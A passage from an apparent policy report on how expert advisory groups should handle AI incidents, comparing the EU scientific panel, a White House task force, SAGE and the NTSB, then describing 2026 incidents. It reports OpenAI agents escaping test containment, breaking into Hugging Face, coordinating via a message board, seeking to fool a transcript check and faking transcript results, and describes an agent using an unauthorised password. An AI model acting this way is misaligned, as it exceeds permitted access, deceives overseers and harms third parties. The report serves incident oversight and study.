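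### Scientists with no ties to providers

The European Union's AI Act excludes developers from its scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can have up to 60 members under the Commission's rules. Members must have relevant expertise and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They declare their interests publicly and may not take instructions from anyone.

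This deals with most conflicts of interest when members are appointed, so the panel should need fewer recusals than the American cyber board did. But somebody still has to decide how much independence is enough. An OpenAI employee clearly can't join. A professor whose students depend on OpenAI's computing credits is a harder case, and so is someone who left the company last year and kept their shares.

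The panel's distinctive power is to issue a "qualified alert", a warning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. The alert must name the provider and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The Commission may then investigate, but it doesn't have to.

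The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. The panel can't order a company to do anything, but it can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work. A provider that refuses a request from the Commission or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

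The European Commission appointed the experts on the AI Act scientific panel in June 2026 to serve in a personal capacity, and called a special meeting with Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on 9 October. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which people lost control of models. The AI Office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

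Outsiders are right to ask for every instance, because a developer that chooses its own examples can choose flattering ones. The timing is less impressive, since the special meeting came about twelve weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. When the panel first met in person, on 23 November, it was still working out the scope of its initial work on loss of control, cyber risk and other subjects. Some of the delay is due to the panel being new, as the European Commission's enforcement powers over these models only began in August. But nothing so far suggests that the panel could advise within a day, and the Commission describes the panel's role as supporting enforcement, which is slower than emergency response.

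### Officials who consult developers

The White House's Super Intelligence Force is a group of officials. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* names three other leaders: Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

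Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group's reported charter adds Defense Secretary Hegseth and two "external participants", former White House AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

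The force adopted that charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This began a 120-day term (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so the term should end in mid-February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility.

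None of the reported members currently works for a developer, which is an advantage over the cyber board. However, judging by the careers described in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, the leaders lack the technical knowledge to interpret a model's logs themselves. Clayton has an engineering degree but made his career in law and financial regulation, Ferguson is a lawyer, and Michael was an executive at Uber. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Clayton has defended the team's "diverse skill sets", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Those skills might suit a group that sets policy, but the team would still need a separate technical advisory group.

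The force has turned to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a standing group of outside advisers, for technical advice. Gold reports that the council will assess risk in three areas, including "model control and accountability". According to CNA, Clayton told a television interviewer that Sacks would lead a risk study. This is presumably the council's assessment, since Sacks now serves on the council. Sacks is a venture capitalist with expertise in technology investment, not in testing models, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

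Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. It places far fewer limits on conflicts involving friends, former colleagues or jobs an official might want next. How it applies to Sacks and Rice depends on whether they formally hold government appointments. A panel judging whether a particular company's model is safe would need an additional recusal rule, but the Hindustan Times account of the charter mentions none.

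The group's authority is also unclear. MeriTalk reported that Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the role carried, or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. But several members run agencies that already have legal powers, and Clayton has said the government will pursue wrongdoing through the FTC or the Justice Department.

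This gives the force more power than the cyber board had, but it also makes it harder to get candid accounts from companies, a problem the cyber board mostly avoided. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton uses that phrase for the government's role and also calls for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies. A developer that explains an incident to the force may be explaining it to the chairman of an agency that can sue. The Justice Department has its own AI task force, whose duties include organising criminal and civil cases and acting as the main contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

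Fear of punishment can also make companies report incidents. The force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", and a developer that expects officials to find out anyway has good reason to tell them first. This is likely to produce prompt notice of an incident, but less likely to produce an engineer's honest guess about the cause, which is what a technical group needs most in the first two days.

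On 3 December, members of the force met six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary safety accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of its models, and to aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by the end of January. These auditors could be useful witnesses after an incident because they would already know the systems. But the company under investigation would have hired them, so they are a poor substitute for experts appointed by someone else.

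At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but the companies' agreement adds little support because they have an interest in a reassuring answer. A technical group would have said who examined the evidence and how sure those people were.

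### The argument over SAGE's members

Officials and independent experts can also sit together, as they do on Britain's SAGE. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser appoints the members and, under the guidance, should include a wide range of disciplines and avoid relying too heavily on particular experts. For a pandemic, the Institute for Government lists epidemiologists, virologists, clinicians, behavioural scientists and data scientists. Covid-19 showed that these criteria don't fully determine who should sit on the group.

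One complaint was that disease modellers had too much weight and people with practical experience of local public health had too little. In 2021 two House of Commons committees concluded that groupthink among scientists and ministers had contributed to the slow early response, and that the government's advisers had drawn too little on expertise from other countries. Even when a group covers many disciplines, most of its members may have read the same papers and worked from the same plan.

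The same could easily happen with AI. Ten specialists in model behaviour would probably agree that an agent used a password it shouldn't have had. They wouldn't know what happens in a hospital when the appointment system goes down, and they might all miss the same things about how attackers work. The group needs somebody from security and somebody who runs the affected service, even if neither can explain how a model learns.

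The government also kept the members' names secret at first. The chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, said this protected them from lobbying and threats to their safety. These worries are reasonable, and they would apply to people whose advice could move an AI company's share price. But secrecy prevented outsiders from checking who was missing or had a conflict of interest. The government published a list of the experts in May 2020, after considerable public pressure.

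By then the press had discovered that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, and Ben Warner, a data scientist in the prime minister's office, had attended meetings. The government said they were not members and had gone to listen and occasionally ask questions. Attendees gave journalists differing accounts of how much the two men influenced the discussion. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, objected to their presence and set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which met in public.

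Letting political advisers attend has some benefit, because they hear the scientists' uncertainty first hand, before a summary removes it. But experts may speak differently, perhaps without noticing, in front of someone who can end their access to government. A fair compromise would let political advisers ask questions at the start and hear the conclusions at the end, but exclude them while the experts deliberate. The accident board treats manufacturers in much the same way.

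### Permanent groups and groups called for one event

A group called for one event can have members chosen to fit the problem, while a permanent group already has contracts, security clearances and some experience of working together. The Institute for Government records that a standing advisory group on new respiratory viruses held its first extraordinary meeting about the new coronavirus on 13 January 2020. The group on public behaviour wasn't permanent, so officials had to reconvene it, which they did in February. That gap is what one would expect if assembling people takes time, but this is only one comparison, and the standing group had good reason to meet first because respiratory viruses were its speciality.

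The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which 26 members of the US House of Representatives founded in November 2026, plans to convene temporary groups of developers, independent experts and officials after AI security incidents. These groups would brief lawmakers and help find solutions, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Seven of the 26 founders are Republicans, which might help the idea survive a change of majority. However, a caucus is an informal association that cannot compel evidence, and it is hard for a developer to admit a mistake in a briefing for politicians.

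Temporary groups can also lack legal protection for meeting in private. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, set up in 2006, let companies that run services such as power grids and banks discuss threats with officials. It was exempt from the law that normally opens federal advisory meetings to the public, and any new working group under it could start with the same exemption. The Department of Homeland Security ended the council in March 2025.

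The department's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lacks legal protection for the companies that take part, according to press reports. If so, it gives their lawyers no reason to let them speak freely. An AI developer would face the same problem as a power company, or a worse one, because its rivals might also attend the meetings.

Permanence doesn't guarantee independence either. The obvious permanent source of official expertise in the US is the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director, after one lost the job within days of starting in April and the next resigned a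 few months later. It had also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring it more attention and money, which it badly needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press report doesn't show that anyone has changed a finding. But if the centre doesn't publish its findings, outsiders can't tell whether they have been changed, and after an incident the public would have to rely on what the developer and the government say.

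### Expertise, independence and speed

No group can have the most knowledgeable people, be completely independent and give an answer the same day. The developer's engineers are quick and know the model, but they aren't independent. The European panel is independent but slow. A hastily assembled group of professors might be fast and independent, but its members would spend the first day learning how the agent works.

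The balance can change as an incident goes on, though. In the first few hours, the group should give up independence, because only the developer can save the evidence quickly. Two or three independent experts from a permanent roster should join the call, mainly to see what the developer does and to write down what it doesn't know. Over the next few days, the developer should remain as a party, answering questions and correcting factual errors. Rivals should run the same tests on their own models and hand over the results, but should not help decide who was at fault.

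Once the group starts explaining the cause, independence becomes much more important and speed less so. Staff of the developer and its rivals should leave the group at this stage, along with anyone who approved the model before release. The remaining members need a chair whom neither the developer nor a political adviser can dismiss, and a regulator willing to compel evidence on their behalf.

This arrangement borrows most from the accident board, whose method has lasted for decades in an industry where the manufacturer also knows more than anyone else. The arrangement's weak point is staffing. The accident board can employ its own engineers and investigators, but a government centre on $10 million a year can't easily compete with frontier developers for staff. The natural recruits would be people who recently left those companies, and it would make sense to keep them off cases involving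 their old employer for a year or two. Barring them from every developer's cases might leave nobody who understood the logs, because there are so few frontier developers.

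## What is written down and who may read it

After an incident, the members of an advisory group go back to their ordinary jobs, so anyone who wants to check their advice has to rely on what somebody saved or wrote down. The evidence, the experts' advice about it, and the decisions that officials or the developer then made should be kept in separate files, because different people need to read them. Few people outside the investigation need evidence such as the saved model, but everyone affected by a decision has some claim to know the reasons for it.

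### Evidence, advice and decisions

The preserved evidence should include the exact version of the model, its instructions and settings, the transcripts (the full text of what the model received and wrote), and the developer's and victim's logs. The settings matter because these models generate text partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. Each item needs a label that gives its source, when it was copied and who has handled it since. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets later investigators check that nobody has altered the file.

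Whoever keeps the log should also note what is missing from it. In the freight case described earlier, the developer failed to record two hours of the agent's activity. Without a note about the gap, a reader could easily assume the agent did nothing during those hours. Old transcripts are also worth keeping because a developer can search them for earlier incidents, as Anthropic did in 2026.

The record of advice should contain the question, the evidence the experts saw, their conclusion, their confidence in it and any dissent. The question should appear in the official's own words. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), some questions to SAGE's subgroups were vague, and others required more detail than the evidence could support. Experts often had to clarify or change a question before they could answer it. If the record contains only the answer, a later reader won't know that this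 happened.

The record should also explain what kind of number it contains. SAGE's modellers produced scenarios of what could happen under stated assumptions, but ministers often treated them as forecasts. When events turned out differently, newspapers and politicians criticised the modellers for being wrong. Readers could misunderstand the 15% failure rate in the freight case in the same way.

The record of decision should include who made the decision, when, under what legal power and on what grounds. If the decision-makers departed from the experts' advice, they should explain why in the record. The record would also help the experts. SAGE's chairs deliberately didn't report ministers' discussions back to the group, which protected it from political influence but left its members unsure what had happened to their advice. One subgroup's chair told the Inquiry that advice "often appeared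 to disappear into a black hole".

A developer makes many of the early decisions in an AI incident, so it needs to keep a decision record as well.

### SAGE's minutes

SAGE's official written output during Covid-19 was its minutes, which the secretariat drafted and the co-chairs approved. They went to departments across government after each meeting, and gave a consensus view without recording who said what. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged that this consensus approach worked on the whole. It added at most two days, by one participant's estimate, and ministers didn't have to choose between rival experts. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, argued that a prime minister who heard several opinions would simply ask his two top advisers which one to believe.

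SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling subgroup, thought this gave ministers too few options. Chris Whitty, SAGE's co-chair, pointed out that he and Patrick Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed ministers, and that officials could attend the meetings. That helps the people who were present, but an official who reads the minutes later may think the experts agreed more than they did.

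The minutes also included ratings of the experts' confidence only occasionally, which Whitty regretted. The Inquiry wants future minutes to state the level of confidence and explain the main uncertainties, but thinks recording every variant of opinion would take too long.

SAGE published its minutes late as well. The UK Government's *Enhanced SAGE Guidance*, in force in 2020, suggested that the best time to publish was often after the emergency. This was reasonable for a short event such as the near collapse of a reservoir dam in 2019, but Covid-19 had no obvious end. Meanwhile, ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, and the public had no good way to check the claim.

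On 23 April, Vallance and Whitty (2020) told Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that the SAGE secretariat expected to publish evidence roughly once a month. Some papers still needed their authors' permission. On 19 May the committee complained that 92 of 120 papers remained unpublished, according to Research Professional News' *Science and Technology Committee inquiry calls for a better distinction*. The minutes of the first 34 meetings were published on 29 May, four months after SAGE first met. The Government Office for Science's *Government publishes SAGE minutes* said officials were withholding the minutes of meetings after 7 May because policy advice was still "under live consideration".

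Publication then became routine. The government had released 684 SAGE papers and minutes by the end of April 2021, though the Institute for Government notes that it didn't always meet its one-month target.

Clark argues in LSE's *Between science and policy* (2020) that people need to see expert advice to confirm a claim that it is being followed. He is right, but they also need the record of decision, because the advisory group's minutes don't show what ministers did with the advice or why.

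The current guidance no longer recommends waiting until the emergency is over, but its rules on minutes are looser than the old version's. SAGE's members used to check the minutes for technical accuracy, and subgroups had to keep minutes too. Now the UK Government asks only the chair to check them, and a subgroup needs only "an appropriate record". This is quicker, but if the draft omits an expert's doubts, the expert may not find out in time to object. An AI advisory group could give each member an hour to correct the record, which is a small delay even in an emergency.

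### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The United States has stricter rules, at least on paper. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because some advisory committees seemed to lack adequate oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*. There are about 1,000 such committees in any given year. Each must be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view, as ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* explains. Members don't all have to be neutral, so a committee on an AI incident could probably include a developer's engineer if other members had different interests.

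*Advisory committee procedures* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2022), the text of the law, requires committees to announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public and let interested people submit statements. Committees must also keep detailed minutes that list who was present and describe the discussion completely and accurately. Such minutes ought to record dissent better than SAGE's consensus minutes did. The public can also inspect working papers and drafts.

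Exemptions let a committee close part of a meeting to protect classified information, trade secrets or confidential commercial information, among other things, and let an agency withhold documents on similar grounds. The Digital Media Law Project's *Access to Federal Advisory Committee Meetings* stresses that a committee must keep as much of the meeting open as possible. After an AI incident, almost any useful discussion of the logs would involve a trade secret or a weakness that someone could exploit, so the open part might be short.

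The Act doesn't suit emergencies very well either. Agencies normally have to announce a meeting 15 days ahead, though they can give less notice in exceptional circumstances. The Cyber Safety Review Board was exempt from the Act, and so is any group made up entirely of federal employees. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, can also exempt a committee that his office sets up or uses if he decides that national security prevents it from complying. A technical group that advised his Super Intelligence Force might therefore never have to publish anything.

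### The accident board's docket

The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its evidence separately from its conclusions. Once investigators have finished most of the fact-finding, the Board opens a public docket, an online file that typically contains factual reports, interview transcripts, photographs and test results. It also contains the arguments that manufacturers and other parties submit. The Board often publishes its analysis and its finding on the cause months later, and anyone can then check whether the evidence supports the finding.

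Some material stays out of the docket. The Board is not allowed to release cockpit voice recordings, and it publishes only the relevant parts of the transcripts. A model's conversations with customers would need similar care. The Board can disclose a trade secret to protect health and safety, but it must first let the owner comment, unless the delay would be dangerous. This would be a good rule for AI incidents because the developer could comment on a disclosure but not block it.

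The law bars the use of the Board's reports in civil suits for damages, but under the Board's regulations the bar covers only its analysis and its finding on the cause, not the investigators' factual reports. If a factual report records that a bolt was missing, a victim's family can use that in court, but they need their own expert to show that the missing bolt caused the crash.

This compromise would also work well for AI. The experts could write frankly about the cause, and injured people would still have the logs. Some fear would remain, because the bar doesn't apply to prosecutors or regulators.

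The Board can only recommend changes, but the transport secretary must answer each recommendation to the department publicly and in writing within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal. An AI advisory group should ask officials and developers for the same, but within days instead of months.

### Why people avoid writing things down

Suppose an engineer tells the advisory group that the developer's logging had been unreliable since spring and that her team kept postponing the repair. If anyone writes this down, people suing the developer may obtain the record, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, including emails and meeting notes.

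Freedom-of-information laws apply to documents that public bodies hold, so they may not cover a developer's internal note until the developer gives a copy to a government advisory group. Exemptions for commercial secrets may protect that copy, but officials and judges decide whether they apply. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, although a plaintiff can still demand the company's own copy.

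A regulator may read the engineer's comment as an admission that the company knew about the fault. If someone leaks the note, legal exemptions are little help, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

People who want to avoid leaving written records telephone, or show a document on a screen without handing it over. This protects them but leaves the group dependent on memory. Their caution is understandable, but it doesn't always justify secrecy, because a company that knew about a dangerous fault and kept selling the product should worry about its records.

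### Investigations run by lawyers

Lawyer-client privilege keeps confidential communications between lawyers and their clients out of court, so that people can be honest when they ask for legal advice. In the United States, a related rule called the work-product doctrine protects most documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule covers the underlying facts. Emailing a log to a lawyer doesn't make the log privileged, but an expert's explanation of it may be privileged.

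A company often has its law firm hire the people who investigate an incident, so that legal privilege can protect their work. The investigators report to the lawyers, who decide which engineers may read the findings and whether to ask for a written report at all. Showing the report to outsiders can end the protection, so the lawyers have good reason to keep it from customers, rivals and any advisory group.

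In a study published in 2023, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, about how legal privilege affects cybersecurity. To keep findings privileged, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and strictly limited who in the company could see their conclusions. A company could pay for a good investigation while its own security staff learned little from it. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but AI developers have the same incentives.

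A case involving the bank Capital One probably made lawyers more cautious. In 2019 the bank disclosed a breach that affected about 100 million people in the United States, and the security company Mandiant investigated under the direction of the bank's lawyers. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the plaintiffs. The court found that the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit, and that about 50 employees and four regulators had received Mandiant's. The plaintiffs got useful evidence, but a careful lawyer would conclude that the next report should go to fewer people.

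A developer can run two separate investigations of an incident. One team works with the advisory group on what happened and how to prevent it from happening again, and another helps the developer's lawyers. This costs more than a single investigation, and the teams may contradict each other. The developer should agree before any incident to give the first team's findings to the advisory group, because the developer's lawyers are unlikely to agree afterwards. Legislators could help by specifying that sharing these findings doesn't waive legal privilege.

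### Early or late publication

When he released SAGE's minutes, Vallance argued that openness would let others add to the group's understanding and offer new interpretations. After an AI incident, an outside researcher might notice that all the experts' tests used the same kind of task. Early publication also makes it harder for anyone to rewrite the advice once the outcome is known. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) goes further, arguing that once people understand that SAGE only advises, "there can be no real argument" with publishing its minutes and evidence. This is too sweeping for AI, because evidence about an attack may show others how to repeat it.

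The Inquiry recommended publishing advice and minutes at the earliest opportunity, unless there were good reasons not to, such as commercial confidentiality, personal safety, national security or legal privilege. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) accepts the principle but leaves ministers more discretion. It argues that sharing technical advice in a novel emergency could do harm, and says the government of the day would consider the nature of the emergency, the maturity of the advice and public opinion.

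The nature of the emergency is a fair consideration, for the reason just given. Immature advice is a weaker reason to delay publication. The web page for *SAGE 39 minutes* (2020) warns readers that the document was the best assessment of the evidence at the time of writing, and an AI group could publish its advice with a similar warning. Public opinion is a bad reason, because a government gains most from withholding advice that it has ignored.

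Publication may also make experts more guarded. SAGE continued to work after its first Covid-19 minutes came out, meeting another 66 times, but nobody knows whether its members would have spoken more freely in private.

On balance, an AI group should publish its conclusions within a day or two and hold back the dangerous details until the developer has fixed the fault.

### A one-page advice record

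The form below is one way to do this. It uses the freight case at hour 48, when officials were asking about the hospitals.

| Field | Restricted version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Advice 3, hour 48; replaces advice 2 | Same |
| Question asked | "Will this happen again, and should the hospitals stop using the agent?" | Same |
| Question answered | Does the hospitals' version have the fault, and what would switching it off do? | Same |
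| Advisers | Five names, with employers and financial interests | Same, unless a member faces threats |
| Evidence seen | Saved model and instructions, with hashes; both companies' logs; full transcripts of 40 test runs | Saved model, both companies' logs, 40 test runs |
| Evidence missing | Two hours of the developer's log; the hospitals' exact settings | Same |
| Conclusion | The agent used an unauthorised password in 6 of 40 runs, after the search steps in the annex. The hospitals' version probably has the same fault. | The agent used an unauthorised password in 6 of 40 runs. The hospitals' version probably has the same fault. |
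| Confidence | High that the fault is repeatable; moderate about the hospitals' version; low about how often it would happen there. The test rate is not a forecast. | Same |
| Dissent | Named expert: the hospitals' version may be safe because it has fewer permissions. Repeat the test with those permissions. | One of the five thinks the hospitals' version may be safe because it has fewer permissions. |
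| Options | Switch it off: no further break-ins, but delayed appointments. Block its access to outside systems, using the settings in the annex: less delay, some remaining risk. | Same, without the settings |
| Next review | Hour 60, or immediately if a hospital finds an unexplained log-in | Same |
| Decision | Officials add the number of the decision record | Same |
| Withheld | Nothing | Search steps, settings and transcripts, until the developer fixes the fault; review in 30 days |

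The secretariat should fill in the form during the meeting. The dissenting expert should write the entry on dissent, because the majority may make the objection sound weaker than it is. If the developer disputes a fact, its comment should go next to the experts' text, not replace it.

Officials, the developer and the hospitals' security staff would get the restricted version. Rival developers should get the search steps before the public does, so they can use them in their own tests. A handling label should limit how widely they can share the steps.

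Officials and developers may find the entry on withheld material the hardest to accept, since they might prefer to omit material without saying so. But stating what was withheld and why lets readers challenge the reason.

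## How outside investigators worked on the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Both companies then agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and assesses their risks, examine the evidence. Its work shows what outside experts can learn from a frontier developer's records, and how much that depends on the terms they accept. METR wasn't a technical advisory group, though, because it had no officials to advise and started after the danger had passed.

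### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. From 8 July the agents got around both limits, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly with credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. They gained administrator-level access to some of those systems and copied four private code repositories.

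Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had told law enforcement, and it knew that an AI agent was behind the attack but not whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI revealed suspicious activity by agents on its network. This was a separate break-in from the one at Hugging Face, and at first nobody connected the two. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Using evidence from both companies, OpenAI told Hugging Face that day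 that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool caught agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the store and crashed it. Responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store, so they took it offline, saved its contents and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

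Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That's fair, though the warnings were harder to interpret at the time. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so an engineer who sees one scanning a network may think the test is working. Different people had also seen different parts of the problem, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board in early July.

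### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI agreed terms for an independent investigation on 29 July, nine days after it discovered its agents' role. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated and wrote a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

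The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out in their draft reports that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them much more data. By the end of six days on site, they had worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and had interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

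The extra days helped the investigators correct a mistake. Until the third visit, they thought that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, usually one that was assigning work to hundreds of others.

The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough records. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From the matches, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Any advisory group could run the same check in an afternoon. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the test isn't fully independent, but it is much better than accepting a developer's word that it has handed everything over.

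OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good. Regulators and rivals that train their models in similar ways would probably most want answers to the excluded questions. According to The Decoder, METR had itself proposed in July that investigations should look for causes in training, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

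OpenAI also chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. It explained that agents first took administrator control of the software store on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. These dates excluded the message boards of May and the break-in at OpenAI itself on 19 July.

Before publication, OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some figures and some details of how it had trained the main model. The investigators kept the right to describe the terms of their work and to warn readers if OpenAI had removed something important that the text didn't mention. They reported no such removals, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

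The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. To their credit, they admit that this influenced some of their choices during drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. METR needs OpenAI's invitation to investigate another incident, whereas the accident board can investigate a crash without being invited by Boeing.

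### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face had described its attacker as "an autonomous AI agent". Its own records showed much of what happened (more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)), but only OpenAI's records showed that hundreds of agents were coordinating.

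The investigators also changed the explanation of why the attack happened. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the hundreds of agents involved in the attack were mainly trying to find out how the test was marked. Many had impossible tasks, because the test's designers had overestimated what could be done with the specified weakness. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct final answer, but they expected a second check of their transcripts to fail them for cheating, and they seem to have been looking for a way past it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

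How developers can prevent similar incidents depends on why the agents acted as they did. If the agents had been trying to get the answers, developers could guard the answers better. But if an impossible task led the agents to look for ways to fool the marker, developers also need to remove impossible tasks and give agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck. Rivals that use the same test would want to know this even if their own agents had never left the test environment.

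The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. This rarely stopped them, though one decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did so.

### What they couldn't establish

The agents had developed ways to make their own transcripts show results that never occurred, so some of the evidence was fake. The investigators found such fakes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and all of these were obviously small tests. They saw no sign of more ambitious fakes but couldn't rule them out, because good fakes are hard to spot.

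There was also too much material for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol was one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, although it powered only about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes, including reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and once did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

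They had little choice in the time available. A model from a different company might have had different blind spots, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system read its transcripts.

The investigators also couldn't query the model behind most of the attack, an experimental one that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but it meant nobody could restart the model partway through the attack, change one fact and see whether it still went ahead. An isolated copy under joint control would have made such tests possible.

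On security, readers have to rely more on OpenAI's own account. The company hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its main findings and suggest improvements, but it also describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", an arrangement that can bring an investigation under legal privilege. The phrase "validate key findings" doesn't specify which findings CrowdStrike checked or against what evidence. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to verify it. OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in is therefore the company's own estimate. It may be correct, but an independent investigator should test it.

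### Anthropic's search of its own records

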